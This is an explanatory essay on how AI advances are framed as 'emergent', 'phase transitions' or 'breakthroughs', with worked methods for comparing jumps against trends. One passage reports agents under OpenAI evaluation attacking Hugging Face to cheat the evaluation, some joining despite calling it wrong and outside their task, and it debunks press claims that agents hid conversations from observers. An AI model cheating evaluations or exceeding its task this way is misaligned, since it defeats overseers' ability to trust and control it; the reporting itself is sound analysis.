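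Emergence AI also used the language of physics. Its announcement, *Emergence World*, includes "phase-transitions" among the things the platform can study, because cooperation over long periods tends to "either lock in or fail outright". Akkil and colleagues cite Wei and Schaeffer for thresholds in the abilities of language models, but do not mention that Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many of those thresholds to the metric used. They then write that "analogous phase transitions" in groups of agents can be observed on their platform. Since every town had ten agents, they could not check whether any change became sharper in larger groups.

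For the second experiment, the company ran eight towns for sixteen days, again with ten agents in each, and added a central bank and reputation scores. It published the results on 15 September 2026, and The Guardian reported the same day that the agents had developed slang. Agents running on Mistral's model warned each other that "the ledger remembers", meaning past conduct would count against them, and the phrase appeared more than 5,000 times. In the town with mixed models, a "cold read" meant a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. DeepSeek agents called an agent that builds tools for others a "forge-smith".

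Satya Nitta, the company's executive chair, said that nobody had told the agents to invent a language and that they had developed "new vocabulary, shared meanings and communication conventions". His description also fits slang. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) presented the language as a threat to human oversight, although the article explains what most of its sample phrases mean. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) appeared in 13 languages, fifteen months after the broadcaster fact-checked Gibberlink.

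Other press reports went further. Miranda (2026), in *La IA ya creó su propio idioma secreto*, told Spanish readers that experts could not decipher AI's secret language, beside a picture whose file name includes "terminator-skynet". Schuldt (2026), in *KI entwickelt eigene Sprache*, told German readers that researchers no longer understood it. In Poland, Geekweek Interia ran the headline *Maszyny zaczęły mówić własnym szyfrem. Ludzie tracą kontrolę nad AI* ("Machines have begun to speak in their own cipher. People are losing control of AI"). In Ukraine, 24 Канал added a motive with *Чат-боти створили власну мову й приховують свої розмови від спостерігачів* (2026) ("Chatbots created their own language and are hiding their conversations from observers").

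Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups come to share words, corrected these claims within a day. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) wrote that the experiment had not shown an entirely new language or any deliberate hiding. Some messages were compressed, some used shared metaphors, and some contained jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. SmarterArticles makes a similar case using one of the strangest lines, in which a Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". A reader who knows what a cold read is can work out that three independent reviewers had improved the paper.

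The figures behind the headlines are more striking than the phrases. According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers could not follow about 55 per cent of the messages from Gemini agents in the first days, about half of those from OpenAI's models, over 40 per cent from Claude and about 20 per cent from DeepSeek. They could follow most of what the Qwen and Mistral agents wrote. The most frequent phrase, "The ledger remembers", therefore came from agents whose messages people could mostly read. It is also unclear what percentage would be normal. An outsider who joined a hospital's or a software team's group chat halfway through would miss a good deal of it, and a figure for such cases would make these percentages more informative.

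### What the company sells

Emergence AI sells AI agents to businesses and advertises them as "verified" and "governed". Verdict reported that after the first experiment the company called for guardrails "grounded in formal verification", meaning mathematical proof that software will obey a rule. A finding that ordinary agents become hard to follow is good for a company selling this product. Tech Times UK introduced the company only as a New York AI lab.

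The company's commercial interest makes outside checks of the finding more valuable, though it does not make the finding wrong. The company has published the agents' profiles, the town's constitution and the settings for both experiments, but by 23 September it had not released the full transcripts, so nobody else could recount the unreadable messages. As Baronchelli notes, each town ran only once, which is enough to show that slang can develop this way but not how often it will.

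Independent work suggests the basic effect is real. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), published a day before the Emergence AI story, introduces a platform for repeatable experiments on how agents communicate. In one scenario, an agent must treat a sick alien with instructions from a remote doctor, and the patient gets worse the longer the two talk. Shorthand saves time, so the experimenters had reason to expect it. Their title also uses the word "languages", as newspapers did.

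Baronchelli's own research is much closer to the physicists' use of "transition". In a 2006 model, simple agents met in pairs and proposed names for an object until the whole population agreed on one. The shift to agreement was sharper in larger populations, which is the pattern physicists look for when they compare systems of different sizes. Baronchelli says the new experiments do not demonstrate this pattern.

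### How the stories of 2017 and 2026 compare

The headlines are almost interchangeable, but the experiments had little in common.

| | Facebook, 2017 | Emergence AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Bots in training, which changed with every reward | Finished language models with stored memories |
| Likely reason for the odd wording | The reward ignored English | Agents reused phrases from earlier messages |
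| Example | "i i can i i i everything else" | "The ledger remembers" |
| What the researchers did | Changed the training and continued | Let the towns run and studied the messages |
| False claim in headlines | Engineers shut the bots down in panic | Chatbots are hiding their conversations |

Nothing alarming had happened in the case behind the 2017 story, but the same cannot be said of a case from 2026. In August of that year, the research groups METR and Redwood published an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. According to Baronchelli's summary of the findings, the agents shared a message board, where words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" acquired agreed meanings, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them. The attack was an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. Some agents described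 it as wrong and outside their task but took part anyway.

The shared conventions helped the agents organise the attack but did not cause it. Most of the September headlines were wrong about secrecy and a new language, but right that people may lose track of what large groups of agents are doing. Nitta made this point more carefully, saying that observability is not the same as understandability.

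### Film titles and Bengali

Reports about individual models have mostly concerned skills that nobody expected. In March 2023, *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, a feature by Stephen Ornes in Quanta Magazine, introduced many readers to the results from BIG-bench. It opened with a puzzle in which models had to name the film represented by emoji of a girl and three fish. The smallest model replied that the movie was about "a man who is a man who is a man". Medium-sized models guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the largest correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

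The example is memorable because readers can understand it without a graph, but a graph could have shown whether the middle-sized models were getting closer to the answer. Readers could not see this from the film titles, which were either right or wrong. The example is also only one question, picked because the answers were entertaining. Ornes did include a less dramatic explanation from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thought that the apparent leaps might be the end result of a gradual statistical process. The arguments about metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues published six weeks later would therefore not have completely surprised a careful reader.

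In April, the CBS programme "60 Minutes" made a much stronger claim. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills, and that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, which it "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said in the same segment that after a little prompting in Bengali, the model could translate all of Bengali.

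Google's own paper on PaLM contradicted the presenter. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who had once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, soon pointed out that Bengali made up 0.026 per cent of the training text. PaLM's training text totalled 780 billion tokens, so it included about 200 million tokens of Bengali, enough to fill hundreds of books. Google replied that it had trained PaLM to continue Bengali text but not to translate it or answer questions in it.

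Both statements can be true, and they match the two readings of "not explicitly trained for" that Rogers and Luccioni distinguish. PaLM's training data included plenty of relevant text, but the model was not explicitly taught to translate. Learning to translate from such text is impressive, and GPT-3 had already done it with other languages, improving gradually as the models grew. Viewers, however, heard that a machine had picked up a language without any exposure to it. Pelley introduced the skill as an example of "emergent properties", though nobody on the programme presented evidence that it had appeared suddenly.

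### The mirage paper in the news

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo released their paper on 28 April 2023, less than two weeks after the CBS broadcast. They phrased its title as a question and claimed only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages. Ten days later, Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, published its own account, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). That title is a statement, and it doesn't limit the claim to some abilities.

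The article's summary also uses an older meaning of emergence, from the study of complex systems, when it says that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". Schaeffer and colleagues had compared scoring rules and had not tested for emergence in that sense. The article reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence and concludes that ability grows in a "continuous, linear" way under all of them. But a curve without one dominant jump is not necessarily linear, since it can bend, level off or rise in several uneven steps.

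The most consequential simplification is at the end. Under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", the writer tells readers that they need not worry about "accidentally stumbling onto" AI with general human-level ability. Schaeffer contributed to this impression by telling the writer that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that, because they explained past jumps in scores, on tasks that researchers had already chosen and could mark in several ways. A year later, Schaeffer co-wrote a paper on why test scores had remained so hard to forecast, which showed that even continuous metrics were not enough to forecast scores on multiple-choice tests.

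Some journalists took more care. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* explains how exact-match scoring produces a jump and includes the researchers' warning that language models might still have emergent abilities. It also suggests one possibility that they had not examined, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The Decoder included the warning that Stanford's article left out, even though it had no access to the researchers beyond their paper.

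Quanta Magazine returned to the subject in 2024 with *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The subtitle says that abilities develop gradually "depending on how you measure them", a condition that Stanford's headline left out. The article also says that nobody disputes the gap between large and small models. It illustrates partial credit with the sum 100 plus 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34.

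Four researchers outside the Stanford team then respond. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University says that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will rise abruptly, or when. Jason Wei defends the original reports by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic says that some jumps still appear with continuous metrics and single-step tasks, so "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage". Xia Hu of Rice University expects that better metrics will not explain away the abilities of larger models.

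Even this article overstates the original jump. It says that GPT-3's ability changed at 13 billion parameters "as if with the flip of a switch" and that "suddenly, it could add", but at that size GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a moment of insight in a single model, R1-Zero. Its researchers had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. They gave it no worked examples of reasoning. Partway through training, R1-Zero was solving an equation with nested square roots when it broke off and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back over its steps.

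DeepSeek's paper presented one passage from an intermediate version of R1-Zero as an "aha moment" for both the model and the researchers, and as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce unexpected and sophisticated behaviour. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt did rise from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, but this took thousands of training steps.

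In *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from several openly available models trained only to predict text, including Qwen2.5, and found that some already stopped to check or reconsider their work. Often this did not help, because the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one or repeated its mistake. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the same group then found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had made R1-Zero, also produced "aha" passages without any reinforcement learning.

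So DeepSeek's training did not create the habit of reconsidering, but it could have made the habit more frequent and more useful. That would be an important result, and it is consistent with the rise in accuracy. A phrase such as "aha moment" instead suggests a sudden insight like a person's, when the model already had a way of writing that training could reinforce. The word "wait" is also weak evidence of insight, because the model was trained on text in which many people say it.

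### The "AGI era"

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "about this time", and added that "it might be about this model". AGI usually means AI that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* states the claim in several ways. According to the headline, the era has already begun. The line below it puts humanity only at the "threshold" of AGI, and in the opening sentence the model marks the era's beginning. Brockman's own words are more tentative than any of these, because he is guessing what people will later say. His guess would also be much harder to prove wrong than a claim about a benchmark score, because there is no agreed test for when AGI arrives and many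 outcomes could fit his forecast.

In the second half of its headline, Live Science asks whether GPT-6 Astra has really demonstrated general intelligence. The article reports that independent researchers and benchmark designers think the model's record scores owed much to heavy optimisation of the prompts. That objection concerns how far the scores carry over to ordinary use. It does not show that the model is weak, because a system that needs a carefully built prompt to solve a hard problem has still solved it. The dispute is over whether to call such a system "general", which neither record scores nor criticism of the prompts can settle.

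### Who supplies the story

In most of these cases, the striking phrase came from the people who had done the work. DeepSeek's researchers wrote "aha moment", OpenAI's president gave a date for the arrival of AGI, and Stanford's own institute dropped the question mark from "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" in its headline. The main exception is the Facebook story, where newspapers invented the panic.

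A larger sample also shows companies' influence on AI news. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited as sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

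Brennen and colleagues classified subjects and sources, but did not count words such as "breakthrough" or "emergent". Their sample also predates ChatGPT by four years. Companies now do much more of the leading research, so journalists who want to interview the person who ran an experiment will often have to contact a company. The September 2026 story also depended on a single company. Nitta supplied the main explanation, and his company had chosen the sample phrases and counted the unreadable messages. The best-known outside commentator was Tony Thorne, a slang expert at King's College London, who compared the agents' prose to *Finnegans Wake*.

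## How can a sudden jump be told from fast, steady progress?

A new model can beat the last one by a wide margin without the gain being sudden, because earlier models may have been improving just as fast. Companies can usually point to such a margin when they announce a leap in ability. To check whether the gain was sudden, researchers can fit a trend to the earlier models' scores and estimate how much later the new score would have come at that pace.

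The research group AI Impacts had already applied this method to the history of technology. For each advance, it calculated how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and it counted ten years or more as a discontinuity. The atomic bomb was one of its clearest cases, since chemists had spent centuries making explosives only slightly more powerful. AI improves so quickly that researchers measure its jumps in months of progress instead of years.

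### Months ahead of the trend

Suppose that six models come out four months apart, and that each gets a score for general ability. All the numbers here are invented.

| Month of release | Score | Trend line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 105 | 104 |
| 8 | 106 | 108 |
| 12 | 113 | 112 |
| 16 | 116 | 116 |
| 20 (new model) | 127 | 120 |

The best straight line through the first five scores rises by one point a month and reaches 120 at month 20. The new model scores 127, so its lead is

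months ahead = (score − score on the line) / rise per month = (127 − 120) / 1 = 7

In other words, the line would not reach 127 until month 27.

A trend line fitted to only five earlier models gives an uncertain forecast. Their scores fall up to two points from the line, and the standard formula for forecast error gives a 90 per cent range of about 115 to 125 for month 20. A score of 127 is therefore probably a real exception to the trend, but the new model could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 months ahead of it.

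The calculation also cannot distinguish a jump from the start of a faster trend, and nobody can until later models are scored. If the next two models score 131 and 135, the old pace has resumed from a higher level, and month 20 was a jump. If they score 135 and 143, the pace has doubled.

### Capability indexes

An analyst can make the lead larger or smaller by choosing a different test. Tests that models have nearly solved are especially misleading, because a much better model can gain only a few points. Researchers therefore combine many tests into a capability index. The best known comes from the research group Epoch AI and uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes the formula for one such index:

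chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model therefore need not take every test.

If the slope parameter a is 1 and a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Raising its ability one unit at a time takes that chance to 73, 88, 95 and then 98 per cent, so the gain per unit shrinks from 23 points to 3. An index can correct for this as long as some harder questions remain.

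Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a "big leap" between models has no definite size. For example, METR times how long people take to do software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of these tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

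Measuring a jump by how many months ahead of the trend it is avoids part of this problem. Stretching the vertical axis moves the scores and the trend together, so the trend still reaches a given level on the same date. But a record score is higher than any in the earlier data, so the analyst has to extend the trend upwards, and how well a straight line does this depends on the scale.

### Claude Mythos Preview

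Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own systems. Anthropic called the model a "step change", and the model's *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks.

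The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, used the milder phrase "step up" to compare it with earlier models in a field that was "already rapidly improving". The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level security exercises, whereas no model could complete any of them before April 2025. That comparison covers a year, so it shows very fast progress but not how much of it came with Mythos.

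AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The gain looks like a large improvement in an existing ability when measured in steps, but it can look like a new ability if only finished attacks are counted. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

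Outside experts disagreed about how surprising this was. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that superintelligent AI was "arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, wrote that the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic suggested. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that cybersecurity specialists disagreed over whether Mythos was a major break or an expected next step. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology reported that many cybersecurity professors thought it was "pretty much what was expected". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "a big deal" but compared AISI's undefended network to the world's worst goalkeeper.

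None of these descriptions includes a trend. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and fitted a trend line to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

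This result gives both camps some support. A lead of seven months is large for a single model, but on trend, models would have reached the same ability by about November. Someone who expected it before the end of the year would have been right about the direction but would have overestimated how much time defenders had.

Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that they disagreed with others partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal version was close to GPT-5.5, but the one that Glasswing members received in April was much stronger. Several tests in the first comparisons were also nearly solved, so the difference wasn't clear until researchers published harder ones. Much of Mythos Preview's measured lead came from a few benchmarks, including two of the new ones.

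These tests mostly measured how well a model could exploit flaws that were already known. The evidence on finding unknown flaws is weaker. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model usage for the search, so the organisations may have found more because they looked harder. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which ones were real and serious.

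### Skills without specific training

Anthropic also said that it had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. "Emergent" here means "not explicitly trained for". The skills do not meet the 2022 definition of the term, because smaller and older models already had them to some degree.

The claim is plausible. Someone who understands a large program well enough to repair it knows most of what is needed to see how it could be misused, and Anthropic trains its models heavily on programming. Public text also contains a great deal about past security flaws. As with PaLM's Bengali, a model "not explicitly trained" for a skill may still have had relevant material in its training data. Outsiders cannot check how much there was because Anthropic has not disclosed how it built the model, which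 led the Greek newspaper To Vima to call Mythos a "black box".

If Anthropic is right, any company's model should gain these skills once it becomes good enough at programming. GPT-5.5's smaller lead is consistent with this but does not prove it, because OpenAI may have trained the model directly on security tasks.

### A jump or a faster trend?

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more general way to tell a sudden jump from fast, steady progress. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores of earlier models, including a straight line, a line with one bend and several accelerating curves. They then compared each curve's forecasts with the scores of later models, chiefly over the next six months. Testing the forecasts matters because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly.

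Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Two lines fit these measures best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so the change was both a jump and an acceleration. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line. All three accelerating measures relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

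Anthropic applied the simpler method to its own models. It fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, was only one point above the line. At that stage, it was reasonable to read Mythos Preview's result as a single jump.

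By November it was harder to defend the view that there had been one step at Mythos and no other change. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single step, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line about 1.6 times as steep fitted quite well, as did other combinations.

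The cause is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have started training reasoning models on a large scale a year after OpenAI. METR, however, attributes most of the recent gain to AI systems helping with research. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

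### Models that the public has not seen

Companies often use a model internally for months before they release it, if they release it at all, so the public sees a series with gaps. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published figures that show how large these gaps are. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduced them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three powerful internal models"). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the index.

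| Released model | Score | Unreleased model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 169.9 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August) | 174.6 | August model | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 177.4 | September model | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | November model | 186.3 |

Between August and November, the best released score rose by 4.8 points and the best unreleased score by 10.5. Someone who could use only the released models would have estimated less than half the pace that Anthropic's staff were seeing. If Anthropic released the November model, the public would see a single rise of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2, whereas staff had seen scores reach the same level in two steps, of 6.0 and 4.5 points.

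### Loss as a yardstick

Kaplan published the figures in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed tracking progress by pretraining loss, a model's loss at the end of its initial training on text. This measure is attractive for identifying jumps because it changes smoothly with scale and, unlike a benchmark, does not run out of hard questions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

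But loss does not register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. These are OpenAI's published losses, measured on its own code, beside the scores that Anthropic calculated:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. These results limit Du and colleagues' proposed definition, in which an ability emerges when loss falls below a threshold. The definition may work for models fresh from initial training, but later training can add abilities without changing that loss.

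Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's index, so a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

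The bend does not necessarily mean that research sped up sevenfold. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to enlarge its initial training, then put two years of accumulated improvements into one model. Greg Brockman had described that model in similar terms. On this account, steady work produced a sudden fall in loss because the company released its results together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

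Kaplan wants researchers to keep using loss as an early warning and to combine it with index scores taken after all training is complete and measures of how much of a company's research AI is doing. This would help identify a jump, because a gain in the index without a fall in loss suggests that the gain came from the later stages of training.

### Karpathy's "phase shift"

In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents had crossed a threshold around December 2025 and caused a "phase shift" in software engineering. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. Karpathy went from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80 per cent to agents in December.

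Steady improvement can produce a change like that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a task has 20 steps and takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 80 minutes undoing the damage and writing the code. For simplicity, assume that each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Steps done correctly | Whole tasks done correctly | Average time with the agent |
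|---|---|---|
| 93% | 23% | 81 minutes |
| 95% | 36% | 71 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 35 minutes |

The agent improves by two points from each row to the next. A sensible programmer writes the code by hand until the agent passes about 96.6 per cent, then hands over every task of this kind. Real tasks vary, so the change would be more gradual. But millions of programmers use the same few models, so a single release can make the agent worth using for many of them in the same month.

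METR's measurements of task length can help check whether the agents themselves jumped. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task models could complete doubled about every seven months in METR's original estimate, but about every three and a half months among recent models. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* had already reported that models such as o3 and GPT-5 reached each length one to three months ahead of the trend line. Several early results in a row suggest that the line is too shallow.

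METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, at about 12. At the faster rate of doubling, the trend would have reached about 9 hours by then. The extra 3 hours put Opus 4.6 about six weeks ahead of the trend, which is too small a lead to count as a break when individual estimates are so uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions about how long people take barely changed the doubling time, but that the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

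Tasks in a benchmark are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Progress inside OpenAI was still quick. The company estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

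The evidence from software developers is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

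Karpathy's description therefore fits how programmers work better than it fits the agents' abilities or the supply of finished software. Writing code had been the slow part of many projects. Once agents sped it up, other parts, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to build, limited the pace.

### From under 1 per cent to 70 in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

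The last 30 points of Astra's perfect score came from changing the test conditions, since the model was the same. Under the standard setup, which allows a fair comparison with March, the score still rose about 70 points in eight months.

That rise could have come from steady improvement. Suppose that every environment were equally difficult, that the best model had scored 1 per cent in March, and that ability then grew by the same amount each month. The formula behind capability indexes would give these scores:

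| March | May | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 13% | 38% | 70% |

The first two scores suggested that models could barely do the test, and a straight line through them would have reached only 13 per cent by November. Scores may have risen steadily between March and November, or one model may have produced most of the gain. In either case, the rise would not be a phase transition in the physicists' sense without evidence that the change sharpens in larger systems. A forecast that treated the March score as a lasting limit would still have been badly wrong before the end of the year.

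## What does this language do to public expectations and policy?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the words "breakthrough", "emergent" or "phase transition" change what readers expect from AI. Claims that these words mislead the public therefore rest on research into related topics, such as metaphors, headlines and forecasts. That research supports the claims less than critics of the language might expect.

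### Further leaps

A reader who learns that AI goes through "phase transitions" may conclude that enough computation is certain to produce the next leap, just as water always freezes if it gets cold enough. Wei and colleagues encouraged this reading a little when they called tasks that current models fail "prime candidates" for future emergence.

Forecasts of imminent change do little to change people's views. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment, but they did not change support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones. Only the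 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because it seemed more believable. The headline of the university's news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), left out the small increase in worry.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues used a nationally representative survey to compare two descriptions of AI, one as "social progress" and the other as a "Pandora's box". People who saw the first were more supportive of AI. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. Pandora's box is a story about something nobody can put back, which is close to the idea of an unstoppable leap. But the two frames also differ in whether they present AI as good or bad, and that alone could explain the result.

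Surveys of expected progress could also provide evidence, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, a similar-sounding milestone, the date was 2116. An online critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), cites a more extreme case, where different wording changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. To show that expectations rose after a famous "breakthrough", a survey would need identical questions before and after it. Even then, the results could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of the advance itself.

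Talk of breakthroughs has not made the public enthusiastic about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 per cent expected a negative one. Sixty-five per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and likewise found pessimism about jobs and a demand for government action, along with limited knowledge of the technology.

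### Minds and intentions

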